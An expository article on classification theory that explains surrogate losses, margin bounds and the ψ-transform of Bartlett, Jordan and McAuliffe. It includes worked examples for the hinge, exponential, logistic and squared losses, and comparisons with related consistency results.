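# Surrogate losses and margins: Bartlett's analysis of boosting and neural network classifiers

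## Classification error, surrogate losses and margins

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as spam or not spam to an email, or benign or malignant to a scan. A learning algorithm picks the rule from labelled examples, and the natural aim is a rule that makes few mistakes. Most practical algorithms replace the count of mistakes with a surrogate loss, a quantity that a computer can minimise efficiently. Since the 1990s the statistician and computer scientist Peter Bartlett and his coauthors have worked out when this replacement is safe and how much accuracy can be lost. They have also studied why classifiers with very many parameters, such as neural networks and votes among many classifiers, often predict well on new inputs.

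### The setting

Each input x has a label y, which is either +1 or −1. The learning algorithm receives n pairs (x, y), drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution, and produces a score function f that assigns a real number to each input. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label, and the classification error R(f) is the probability that this sign differs from y on a new pair from the same distribution.

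Some error is usually unavoidable. Suppose η(x) is the probability that the label is +1 given the input x, and 70 per cent of patients with identical test results have a disease, so that η(x) = 0.7 for those results. Predicting +1 for these patients is wrong 30 per cent of the time and predicting −1 is wrong 70 per cent of the time, so no amount of data brings the error at this input below 0.3. The best possible rule predicts the more likely label at each input. Its error, called the Bayes error R\*, is the average over all inputs of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x).

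A learner can therefore hope to reduce only the excess error, R(f) − R\*. In the lecture notes *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, Rigollet (2015) shows that this equals the average over all inputs of a quantity that is |2η(x) − 1| where f picks the less likely label and zero elsewhere. Picking the less likely label adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the probability of error at an input where η = 0.7, but only 0.02 where η = 0.51.

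### Why algorithms do not minimise mistakes directly

Since the distribution is unknown, the obvious approach is to choose the f that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample. This is hard even for halfspaces, which are linear classifiers that split the inputs with a flat boundary. Linear programming quickly finds a halfspace that labels every training example correctly, if one exists. Otherwise, finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is an NP-complete problem, and most researchers expect that such problems have no efficient algorithm.

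Finding even an approximately optimal halfspace is hard in the worst case. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that finding a halfspace that agrees with 51 per cent of the examples is NP-hard, even if a very simple rule, an "and" of yes/no features, agrees with 99 per cent of them. Always predicting the more common label already achieves at least 50 per cent. The theorem applies to algorithms that must return a halfspace. For algorithms free to return any kind of rule, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) lists hardness results that rest on cryptographic and average-case assumptions, and none that rests on NP-hardness alone.

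The difficulty comes partly from the shape of the loss. The margin, y f(x), is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size reflects how far the score is from changing sign. The 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, is a step function of the margin, equal to 1 below zero and 0 above it. Because a step is flat almost everywhere, a small change to the parameters usually leaves the loss unchanged, so an algorithm has no information about which direction would reduce it. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) suggest in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that the step's lack of convexity is a likely cause of the difficulty, though they note that this is not a proof.

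A surrogate loss φ replaces the step with a nonnegative function of the margin, usually a convex one. If f depends linearly on its parameters, the average of φ(y f(x)) over the sample is then a convex function of those parameters. Every local minimum is a global minimum, and standard methods can approach it. Four surrogates recur throughout the literature:

| Loss | φ(v), where v is the margin | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
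| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 (mistakes) | 1 if v ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − v) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−v) | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−v)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Squared | (1 − v)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide empty strip around it, use the hinge loss. AdaBoost, which builds a weighted vote of simple classifiers one at a time, uses the exponential loss. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, and most neural network classifiers today use a multiclass version of it. Least-squares methods use the squared loss, as did many neural networks of the 1990s. The squared loss is a function of the margin because y² = 1, which makes (y − f(x))² equal to (1 − y f(x))².

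A badly misclassified example with margin −5 has a hinge loss of 6 and an exponential loss of about 148. The squared loss is the same for a margin of 2, which is a confident and correct prediction, as for a margin of 0.

For neural networks, a convex φ does not make the training problem convex, because the output is not linear in the weights. It still gives the training algorithm a useful slope to follow. In 2006 Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe wrote that convex methods had "largely displaced" neural networks in machine learning. That has since reversed, and much of the interest in the theory is now in how far it applies beyond the convex case.

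Multiplying f by ten multiplies every margin by ten but changes no prediction, so the size of a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. Dividing the margin by a measure of the weights' size gives a normalised margin. A voting classifier takes a weighted average of base classifiers that each output +1 or −1. Its weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so its margins are already normalised. If three base classifiers have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the last is wrong, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

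### Overfitting, and the trouble with counting parameters

A low training error would not be enough even if it were easy to achieve. Rigollet gives the example of a rule that memorises the training sample, returning the stored label for every training input and one fixed label for everything else. Its training error is zero, but it does not generalise to new inputs. Fitting the chance features of a sample in this way is called overfitting.

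For a rule f fixed in advance, the training error approaches R(f) as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers. This can fail when the rule is chosen after seeing the data. Suppose a thousand rules guess labels by tossing coins, and the sample has ten examples. Every rule has a true error of one half and a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score. The chance that at least one scores perfectly is about 62 per cent, and an algorithm that minimises training mistakes would then select a perfect scorer. A guarantee must therefore cover every rule the algorithm could have chosen. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability, training error and classification error are close for all rules in the class at once.

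How large a sample this takes depends on the richness of the class. The classical measure is the VC dimension d, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis: the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen, so for lines d = 3. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, give a modern form of the resulting bound. With high probability, every f in the class satisfies

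R(f) ≤ (training error of f) + c √(d/n),

where c is a constant once the required confidence is fixed. Some bound of this kind is available for every distribution exactly when d is finite.

The VC dimension d can differ greatly from the number of parameters. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recall the standard example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have one parameter and infinite VC dimension. In neural networks, however, the two grow together. Bartlett (1993), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*, proved that d is at least proportional to the number of weights in two-layer networks of threshold units. Depth raises d further. For networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, input), Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds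 for piecewise linear neural networks*, showed that with W weights and L layers the largest possible d lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. The VC bound is therefore uninformative unless the training examples outnumber the network's weights.

Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, started from the observation that networks often did well without meeting that requirement, using far fewer examples than weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the mismatch hard to overlook. They trained an image network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pictures and 85.75 per cent on the test pictures,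 or 89.05 per cent with random cropping and weight decay, two common aids to generalisation. If d is about the number of weights and c is 1, the term √(d/n) comes to 5.7, so the bound is useless, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Better constants or a finer measure of the class would not fix the bound. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same network on random labels. It again reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. The class of functions and the sample size were the same in both runs. A bound that depends only on those two things must also hold for the random labels, so it has to allow a gap of about 90 percentage points in both cases.

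Large voting classifiers had raised the same puzzle in the 1990s. In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a letter-recognition task. A single tree had a test error of 13.8 per cent. With five trees, the combined classifier made no mistakes on the training data and had a test error of 8.4 per cent. With 1,000 trees, and more than two million nodes in total, its test error was 3.1 per cent, although an earlier VC-style analysis had predicted that the test error would eventually rise as trees were added.

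None of this contradicts the VC theorem, which covers every distribution, including random labels, and has to be loose for a class this rich. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a class of finite capacity is necessary for a guarantee over all distributions, but a particular network may do well on a particular distribution without one. They also cite learning theorist Mikhail Belkin's remark that the random-label experiment does not by itself rule out bounds that use the training data, such as margin bounds. The two CIFAR-10 runs shared a class of functions but ended at different functions, which may differ in their margins and the size of their weights.

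### From surrogate risk to error, and from sample to population

A lower surrogate risk, the expected value of φ(y f(x)) on a new example, does not always mean fewer classification errors. Take the hinge loss and ten equally likely inputs whose labels are certain. A score function with margin 1 on nine inputs and −11 on the tenth has surrogate risk 1.2 and misclassifies one input in ten. A score function with margin −0.1 on all ten has a lower surrogate risk, 1.1, but misclassifies every input. Both risks are far above the minimum, which is zero here. This leaves the question of whether a surrogate risk close to its minimum guarantees a classification error close to the Bayes error. The question does not depend on sample size and would remain even if the learner knew the whole distribution. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe answered it with the ψ-transform, a function computed from φ that converts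 excess surrogate risk into an upper bound on excess classification error.

The other gap is between the sample and the population. The algorithm has only the average of φ over n examples, and that average must be close to its expected value for the function that training selects. This is the overfitting problem again, now for φ instead of the count of mistakes, and changing the loss can help. Bartlett and colleagues point out that bounds exist for functions that minimise a suitable surrogate, even in classes so rich that no such bound is possible for functions that minimise training mistakes. Bounds for a surrogate can use the size of the margin as well as its sign.

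A limited class of functions adds a further cost, since it may contain nothing close to the best score function. For a class F the excess surrogate risk splits into two parts:

R_φ(f) − R_φ\* = [R_φ(f) − inf over F of R_φ] + [inf over F of R_φ − R_φ\*].

Here R_φ is the surrogate risk and R_φ\* is its lowest value over all functions. More data can reduce the estimation error in the first bracket, but reducing the approximation error in the second requires a richer class of functions. If both errors are small and φ is a suitable loss, the ψ-transform guarantees that the classification error is also close to its lowest possible value.

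A margin bound gives an upper limit on R(f) itself. The limit is the fraction of training examples whose normalised margin falls below a threshold γ, plus a term for the complexity of the class. The Bayes error does not appear. Tong Zhang (2004) objected to the margin account on this ground in *Statistical behavior and consistency of classification methods based on convex risk minimization*, arguing that it mixes approximation with estimation, cannot be used to compare losses, and does not show how far a classifier is from the best possible. The objection is fair, but the margin bound is the more direct answer for a user who wants to know how often a trained classifier will be wrong, since that is R(f).

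### The order of the results

The margin results were derived before the ψ-transform. Bartlett presented his bound for networks with small weights in 1996 and published the full version in March 1998 as *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*. Robert Schapire, Yoav Freund, Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee applied related techniques to voting classifiers, first in a 1997 conference paper and then in an October 1998 journal article. In November 2002, Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson published general bounds based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can match random signs.

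Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe circulated their work on surrogate risk and the ψ-transform in 2003 and published it in March 2006. It simplified and extended comparisons that Tong Zhang had made for particular losses. In 2007 Bartlett and Mikhail Traskin proved that AdaBoost is consistent if it stops at a suitable point, meaning that its classification error converges to the Bayes error as the sample grows. In 2017 Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky published margin bounds for deep networks, including ReLU networks, which the weight bound of the 1990s did not cover.

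## The ψ-transform: from surrogate risk to classification error

The ψ-transform concerns only the error that comes from minimising a surrogate loss instead of the count of mistakes. To isolate it, Bartlett and colleagues suppose that the learner knows the whole distribution and may choose any function of the input. (Strictly, the function must be measurable, which rules out only functions too irregular to have a well-defined expected loss.) Their main result is the inequality

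ψ(R(f) − R\*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ\*,

which holds for every distribution and every f. The function ψ depends only on the loss φ, and calculations at a single input are enough to find it.

### The cost of a wrong sign at one input

A learner that may use any function can choose the score at each input separately. Fix one input, let η be the probability that its label is +1, and let α be its score. With probability η the label is +1 and the margin is α. Otherwise the label is −1 and the margin is −α. The expected loss at this input, the conditional surrogate risk, is therefore

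C_η(α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α).

Let H(η) be the lowest value of C_η(α) over all real scores α. The average of H(η(x)) over the inputs is R_φ\*, the lowest surrogate risk that any function can reach. Let H⁻(η) be the lowest value of C_η(α) over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign, meaning α ≤ 0 when η is above 1/2 and α ≥ 0 when η is below 1/2.

Take the patients with η = 0.7 and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − v). For scores between −1 and 1,

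C_0.7(α) = 0.7(1 − α) + 0.3(1 + α) = 1 − 0.4α.

The risk falls from 1.4 at α = −1 to 0.6 at α = 1. It then rises to 0.9 at α = 2, because a larger score no longer reduces the loss for the 70 per cent who have the disease and increases it for the 30 per cent who do not. So H(0.7) = 0.6. Among scores with the wrong sign, the best is α = 0, which gives H⁻(0.7) = 1. A learner that gives these patients the wrong label therefore has a surrogate risk at least 0.4 above the minimum.

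Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than 1/2. In a population with only one input, minimising the surrogate risk means choosing one number, α. Calibration then requires the lowest risk attainable with a wrong-signed α to be strictly higher than the lowest attainable with any α. If this condition fails at some η, wrong-signed values of α can bring the risk arbitrarily close to its minimum, so minimising the risk need not lead to the right label. The definition excludes η = 1/2 because both labels are equally good there.

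The definition compares infima of the risk rather than minimising scores, because a minimising score may not exist. With the exponential loss and η = 1, for example, the risk e^(−α) approaches zero as α grows but never reaches it. The sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(kα), with k > 0, is not convex and has no minimising score for any η other than 1/2, but Bartlett and colleagues show that it is still calibrated.

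### From the gap to ψ

Let θ stand for |2η − 1|, the amount that choosing the less likely label adds to the probability of error at an input. If +1 is the more likely label, then η = (1 + θ)/2. The opposite case is a mirror image, since exchanging the labels and reversing the sign of α leaves the risk unchanged. The gap function

gap(θ) = H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2)

is thus the least extra surrogate risk that accompanies an extra classification error of θ at one input. For the patients, θ = 0.4 and the hinge gap is also 0.4.

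The ψ-transform is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds the gap. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. If the gap is already convex, ψ equals the gap. Where the gap bulges upwards, ψ replaces the bulge with a straight segment that runs beneath it and meets the curve at both ends.

This last step is needed because R(f) − R\* is an average over inputs. An average excess error of 0.5 might come from an excess of 0.5 at every input, or from an excess of 1 at half the inputs and 0 at the rest. The second combination may have less surrogate risk than the first, and a valid bound has to hold for whichever combination has the least.

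Bartlett and colleagues also show that the gap is continuous, never negative, and zero at θ = 0. The function ψ has the same properties and is convex, so it never decreases on [0, 1].

### The inequality and its proof

The theorem covers any nonnegative loss φ, any function f and any distribution. Let W(x) equal 1 if f picks the less likely label at x, and 0 otherwise. The proof has four steps.

First, write the excess error as an average over the wrongly signed inputs:

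R(f) − R\* = E[W |2η − 1|],

where E stands for the average over the distribution of inputs.

Next, apply ψ to both sides. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Since ψ(0) = 0, inputs with W = 0 contribute nothing, and

ψ(R(f) − R\*) ≤ E[W ψ(|2η − 1|)].

Then replace ψ by the gap, which is at least as large:

E[W ψ(|2η − 1|)] ≤ E[W (H⁻(η) − H(η))].

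Finally, compare with the risk of f itself. Where f has the wrong sign, f(x) is one of the scores over which H⁻ is the lowest value, so C_η(f(x)) is at least H⁻(η). Where f has the right sign, W is zero and C_η(f(x)) − H(η) cannot be negative. At every input, then, W(H⁻(η) − H(η)) is at most C_η(f(x)) − H(η). Averaging over inputs gives

E[W (H⁻(η) − H(η))] ≤ E[C_η(f) − H(η)] = R_φ(f) − R_φ\*.

The four steps together are the theorem. Only Jensen's inequality needs ψ to be convex, and no step needs φ to be.

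A small example shows where the slack comes from. Take two equally likely inputs, with η = 0.7 at the first and 0.9 at the second, and scores of −0.5 and 0.8. Only the first score has the wrong sign, so the excess error is half of 0.4, or 0.2. With the hinge loss, the conditional risks are 1.2 and 0.36, and their lowest possible values are 0.6 and 0.2. The excess surrogate risk is the average of 0.6 and 0.16, which is 0.38. The hinge gap equals θ for every θ, so the theorem gives 0.2 ≤ 0.38. The first input accounts for 0.10 of the 0.18 difference, because a score of −0.5 has a higher hinge risk there than a score of 0. The second accounts for the other 0.08, because 0.8 has the correct sign but is not the best score.

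Jensen's inequality adds separate slack when ψ is curved. The squared loss has ψ(θ) = θ², so for the same two inputs the left side of the inequality is 0.2² = 0.04, while the average of Wψ(|2η − 1|) is half of 0.4², or 0.08.

The inequality bounds excess classification error in terms of excess surrogate risk, but not the reverse, so a function can have a large excess surrogate risk and still classify well. For example, a function that gives every patient with η = 0.7 a score of 0.01 has the right sign and no excess error, yet its hinge risk is 0.996, well above the minimum of 0.6.

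### What the inequality leaves out

The proof does not depend on how f was obtained. The function may be a linear rule, a vote among trees or a neural network, and it may come from successful training, failed training or no training at all. Neural networks are hard to analyse as optimisation problems because their loss is not convex in the weights, but this does not affect the theorem, which concerns φ as a function of the margin.

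The theorem is general, but it does not deal with training samples or algorithms. R_φ(f) is the expected loss on new examples, so a network does not lower it merely by memorising random labels until its training loss is zero. The theorem also does not establish whether gradient descent finds a function with low surrogate risk. The reference point R_φ\* depends on the unknown distribution, so a user who measures a surrogate risk of 0.65 on fresh data cannot tell from that number alone how much of it is excess.

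### Why no better universal bound exists

Bartlett and colleagues prove that ψ cannot be improved without further assumptions. For any excess error θ between 0 and 1 and any ε > 0, they construct a distribution and a function f with R(f) − R\* = θ and an excess surrogate risk of at most ψ(θ) + ε. Any function larger than ψ at θ would therefore fail as a lower bound on excess surrogate risk when ε is small enough.

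The construction needs only two inputs. Every point on the graph of ψ lies on the graph of the gap or on a straight segment between two of the gap's points. So there are values θ₁ and θ₂ and a weight p for which

θ = pθ₁ + (1 − p)θ₂ and ψ(θ) = p gap(θ₁) + (1 − p) gap(θ₂).

Suppose the first input has probability p and the second 1 − p, and the label +1 has conditional probability (1 + θ₁)/2 at the first and (1 + θ₂)/2 at the second. Then +1 is at least as likely as −1 at both inputs. At each input, let f take a wrong-signed score with conditional risk H⁻, or within ε of H⁻ if no score attains it. The excess error is pθ₁ + (1 − p)θ₂ = θ, and the excess surrogate risk is within ε of ψ(θ).

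A deliberately odd loss shows this at work, and shows why the gap alone would not do. It equals 4 for margins of zero or less and 0 for positive margins, with two exceptions: it is 3 at a margin of −1 and 2 at a margin of 1. Suppose η is at least 1/2. An ordinary positive score has risk 4(1 − η), which is the lowest available. An ordinary negative score has risk 4η, while a score of exactly −1 has risk 3η + 2(1 − η) = 2 + η, which is lower once η exceeds 2/3. Subtracting and substituting η = (1 + θ)/2 gives

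gap(θ) = min{4θ, (5θ + 1)/2}.

This loss is calibrated because the gap is positive for every θ above zero. The gap rises quickly to 4/3 at θ = 1/3 and then more slowly to 3 at θ = 1, so its graph lies above the straight line joining its endpoints. That line, ψ(θ) = 3θ, is the largest convex function below the gap.

At θ = 0.5 the gap is 1.75 and ψ is 1.5. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, one with η = 1/2 and a score of −2, the other with η = 1 and a score of −1. At the first input, both labels are equally likely, so the score adds no excess error, and its surrogate risk of 2 is the minimum. At the second, the score gives the wrong label, and its surrogate risk is 3 while the minimum is 0. Averaged over the two inputs, the excess error is 0.5 and the excess surrogate risk is 1.5. An inequality with the gap in place of ψ would be false, because it would require an excess surrogate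 risk of at least 1.75.

The bound is optimal only among bounds that hold for every distribution. It is not tight for most distributions, and a tighter bound holds when η is rarely close to 1/2.

### Calibration, positivity and convergence

A learner whose surrogate risk approaches R_φ\* would like to know that its classification error approaches R\*. The third part of the theorem, after the inequality and its optimality, settles for which losses this is so. Three conditions are equivalent:

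- φ is classification-calibrated.
- ψ vanishes only at zero, so that ψ(θ) can tend to 0 only if θ does.
- For every distribution and every sequence of functions, if the surrogate risk converges to R_φ\*, the classification error converges to R\*.

Suppose φ is calibrated. The gap is then positive at every θ above zero. Taking the largest convex function below it cannot bring it down to zero at such a θ, because a weighted average of heights is zero only if all the heights are, and the gap has height zero only at θ = 0. So ψ is positive away from zero. Since it is also convex, it increases strictly and has an inverse, and the main inequality becomes

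R(f) − R\* ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R_φ\*).

As the excess surrogate risk shrinks to zero, the right side does too, which proves convergence.

Conversely, suppose φ is not calibrated and the condition fails at some η above 1/2. Take a population with a single input and this η. There is a sequence of scores, all zero or negative, whose conditional risk converges to H(η). The surrogate risk therefore converges to its minimum, but the predicted label is wrong at every step, so the excess error stays at 2η − 1.

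Any loss that guarantees convergence of the error for all distributions also has an explicit bound that is the same for all of them. Without such a bound, a loss already fails on a population with one input.

### A test for convex losses

For a general loss, checking calibration means computing H and H⁻ for every η. For a convex loss φ, it is enough to check the derivative at 0, because Bartlett and colleagues showed that φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) < 0.

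For one direction, differentiating C_η(α) at α = 0 gives (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative when η > 1/2 and φ′(0) < 0. Some positive score therefore has lower risk than zero. Because C_η is convex, it lies on or above its tangent at zero, which slopes down to the right, so every negative score has at least as much risk as zero. The lowest risk among wrong-signed scores is therefore φ(0), attained at zero, and this is strictly more than the optimum.

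The same argument shows that H⁻(η) = φ(0) for every η, which simplifies the transform. For each fixed score, C_η(α) is a straight line as a function of η. The lowest value of a family of straight lines is a concave function, so H is concave and φ(0) − H is convex. The convexification step then changes nothing, and

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

All four common surrogates pass the test. Their slopes at zero are −1 for the hinge and exponential losses, −1/2 for the logistic loss and −2 for the squared loss. The hinge loss is differentiable at zero because its only corner is at a margin of 1. The test depends only on the slope at zero, so it doesn't matter that the squared loss rises again beyond a margin of 1.

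Moving the hinge's corner to zero gives max(0, −v), the loss behind the perceptron, an early algorithm for linear classifiers. This loss is convex and never increases, but it is not calibrated, because a score of zero everywhere achieves the lowest possible surrogate risk, zero, without separating the labels.

That failure can occur even when the loss has no flat part. Bartlett and colleagues show this with a strictly convex, strictly decreasing loss that equals e^(−2v) for margins v up to zero and e^(−v) beyond. Its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. When η is above 1/2, raising the score slightly from zero changes the risk at a rate of 2(1 − η) − η = 2 − 3η. This rate is positive until η reaches 2/3, so raising the score increases the risk. By symmetry, zero is the best score for every η between 1/3 and 2/3.

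At an input with η = 0.6, the surrogate risks of the scores −0.1, −0.01, −0.001 and so on converge to the minimum of 1, yet these scores all predict the less likely label. For this loss, ψ is zero up to θ = 1/3, so a function's surrogate risk can be arbitrarily close to its minimum while its classification error exceeds the Bayes error by 1/3.

Any corner at zero has this effect. The curve is steeper to the left of zero than to the right, so at η = 1/2 a small move away from zero raises the loss on one label by more than it lowers the loss on the other. The increase still outweighs the reduction when η is slightly above or below 1/2, so the surrogate risk is minimized at zero for a range of η around 1/2, whichever label is more likely.

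The example also shows that a surrogate can lie above the 0–1 loss, which makes its risk an upper bound on the error, without being calibrated. This upper bound is a common justification for surrogates. The loss with the corner satisfies the condition because it is at least 1 for every margin of zero or less and positive everywhere else, but it is not calibrated. The condition is necessary up to rescaling, since Bartlett and colleagues prove that any calibrated loss lies above the 0–1 loss once multiplied by some positive constant. If no such constant existed, the loss would come arbitrarily close to zero at some margins of zero or less, and an input whose label is certainly +1 could receive the wrong label with almost no loss.

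Even for a calibrated loss, the upper bound can be nearly useless when labels are noisy. If η = 0.7 at every input, the hinge risk is at least 0.6, so the upper bound on the error is never below 0.6, which is worse than tossing a coin. The ψ-inequality gives a much tighter bound. A function with a hinge risk of 0.61 has an excess surrogate risk of 0.01, so its error is at most 0.31, compared with a Bayes error of 0.3.

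### What the theorem added to earlier work

Several authors had proved parts of this result around the same time. *Large margin classifiers*, a shorter conference version of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe's work, remarks that the earlier conditions on φ are all stronger than calibration.

Zhang came closest. His theorem concerns convex losses whose best score is positive whenever η exceeds 1/2. It also requires constants c > 0 and s ≥ 1 such that

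|η − 1/2|^s ≤ c^s (φ(0) − H(η)) for every η.

Then R(f) − R\* is at most 2c times the (1/s)-th power of the excess surrogate risk. Since |η − 1/2| is θ/2, the condition is equivalent to gap(θ) ≥ (θ/2c)^s. In effect, Zhang bounds the gap from below by a power of θ and uses that power for the risk bound, whereas Bartlett and colleagues use the gap itself. The proofs are similar, and both use Jensen's inequality. Zhang writes that he made no special effort to get the tightest bound.

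For ordinary losses, the ψ-transform gives a small numerical improvement over Zhang's theorem. The exponential loss satisfies Zhang's condition with s = 2 and c = 1/√2. An excess surrogate risk of 0.02 then limits the excess error to 0.200 by his theorem and to 0.199 by the ψ-transform. When the excess surrogate risk is 0.5, Zhang's limit is 1, which is uninformative, and the ψ-transform's is 0.87. The ψ-transform's larger advantage is its scope. It needs no search for constants, applies to nonconvex losses, and comes with a proof that no better bound holds universally. It also covers convex losses whose slope changes so abruptly near zero that the gap vanishes faster than any power of θ. No choice of c and s satisfies Zhang's condition for these losses, but ψ still gives a weak bound.

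Lugosi and Vayatis (2004), in *On the Bayes-Risk Consistency of Regularized Boosting Methods*, needed only a convergence result. They showed that if the surrogate risk of a sequence of functions converges to its minimum, the classification error converges to the Bayes error. They studied boosting with a limit on the total weight of the base classifiers, and assumed a loss that is differentiable, strictly convex and strictly decreasing in the margin, with value 1 at zero and limit 0 for large margins. The exponential loss and a rescaled logistic loss meet these conditions. The hinge loss does not, because it is neither strictly convex nor differentiable everywhere, and neither does the squared loss, because it does not keep decreasing. Lugosi and Vayatis point out that Zhang's condition could replace theirs.

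Their proof separates inputs where η is within some δ of 1/2 from the rest. Mistakes on the first group add at most 2δ to the error. Each mistake on the second costs at least 1 − H(1/2 − δ) in surrogate risk, so such mistakes become rare as the excess surrogate risk shrinks. Keeping track of the quantities turns this into a bound,

R(f) − R\* ≤ 2δ + (R_φ(f) − R_φ\*) / (1 − H(1/2 − δ)),

but a loose one. With the exponential loss and an excess surrogate risk of 0.02, the best choice of δ gives about 0.64, more than three times the value from the ψ-transform. The split treats all mistakes in a group alike, while the ψ-transform charges each mistake according to its own η.

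*Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers* (Steinwart, 2005) covers the hinge loss, and therefore the support vector machine. Steinwart requires the loss to be continuous and "admissible", meaning that every score that minimises the conditional risk has the sign of the more likely label, but does not require it to be convex. Then, for a given distribution and any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that an excess surrogate risk below δ guarantees an excess error below ε. Steinwart proves that δ exists without giving its value, and δ may depend on the distribution. The ψ-transform lets us take δ = ψ(ε) for every distribution, and the loss need not be continuous.

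Steinwart's setting is also wider because his losses can treat the two labels differently. Practitioners often give more weight to mistakes on a rare class, and he shows that a hinge loss weighted this way is not admissible. If errors on the label +1 count double, the best score changes sign at η = 1/3 instead of 1/2. The resulting classifier is right for someone who cares twice as much about those errors, but its error rate does not approach the Bayes error.

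In 2007 Steinwart extended the method from binary classification to arbitrary pairs of losses, one that expresses the real goal and a surrogate that the algorithm minimises. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) describes this as a generalisation of the techniques that Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe had introduced. The textbook chapter *Surrogate Loss Functions* details the central object, the calibration function. For a given input and ε > 0, this is the smallest excess surrogate risk among scores whose expected loss under the real goal is at least ε above the best possible. For binary classification with the hinge or squared loss, it is again the gap C_η(0) − H(η) when ε is at most |2η − 1|. For larger ε it is infinite, because no score at that input can have an expected loss that far above the best possible.

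Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, use this general form by taking the lowest value of the calibration function over all inputs, and then the largest convex function below the result. The inequality that follows has the same shape as the binary one. However, the calibration function can be positive at every input and still have no positive lower bound across inputs. Convergence of the surrogate risk then still implies convergence of the error, but no single inequality covers all distributions. Cheng and Duchi note that the two kinds of guarantee coincide for convex margin losses in binary classification, and the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues shows that they coincide for nonconvex ones too. The general theory is also harder to use. According to *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, Steinwart's techniques are so abstract that each multiclass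 loss takes considerable work, whereas a convex binary loss needs only its slope at zero and the function H.

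## What the common losses guarantee

For a convex calibrated loss, ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2), where θ = |2η − 1|. We compute ψ by finding the score that minimises the conditional surrogate risk at each η, then substituting it back to get H. The excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk for the hinge loss, but it can be about as large as the square root of the excess surrogate risk for the exponential, logistic and squared losses.

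### The exponential loss

For AdaBoost's loss, φ(v) = e^(−v), the conditional risk of a score α is

C_η(α) = η e^(−α) + (1 − η) e^α.

Its derivative is −η e^(−α) + (1 − η) e^α, which is zero when e^(2α) = η/(1 − η). The risk is strictly convex, so the only best score is

α\* = ½ ln(η/(1 − η)),

half the logarithm of the odds. At this score e^(−α) equals √((1 − η)/η), and each of the two terms in the risk comes to √(η(1 − η)). Hence

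H(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)).

The formula also holds when η is 0 or 1. Putting η = (1 + θ)/2 gives η(1 − η) = (1 − θ²)/4, so H is √(1 − θ²). Since φ(0) = 1,

ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

For the patients with η = 0.7, the best score is 0.42 and its risk is 0.917. A score with the wrong sign has a risk of at least 1, so the gap is 0.083, compared with 0.4 for the hinge loss. When θ is small, ψ(θ) is close to θ²/2. Inverting ψ gives a bound of √(2ε − ε²) on the excess error when the excess surrogate risk is ε.

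### Four more losses

The truncated quadratic loss, max(0, 1 − v)², equals the squared loss up to a margin of 1 and is zero beyond it. Its best score, 2η − 1, lies between −1 and 1, where the truncation has no effect, so both losses have H(η) = 4η(1 − η) and ψ(θ) = θ².

Bartlett and colleagues write the logistic loss as ln(1 + e^(−2v)), which gives it the same best score as the exponential loss. Its H is the entropy of the label, −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η), and φ(0) = ln 2. Subtracting gives

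ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)].

The more common form of the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−v)), has the same ψ, because rescaling the margin changes the best score but not φ(0) or the lowest risk over all scores.

For the hinge loss, the earlier calculation at η = 0.7 works the same way for every η above 1/2. The best score is 1, so H(η) = 2 min(η, 1 − η) = 1 − θ and ψ(θ) = θ.

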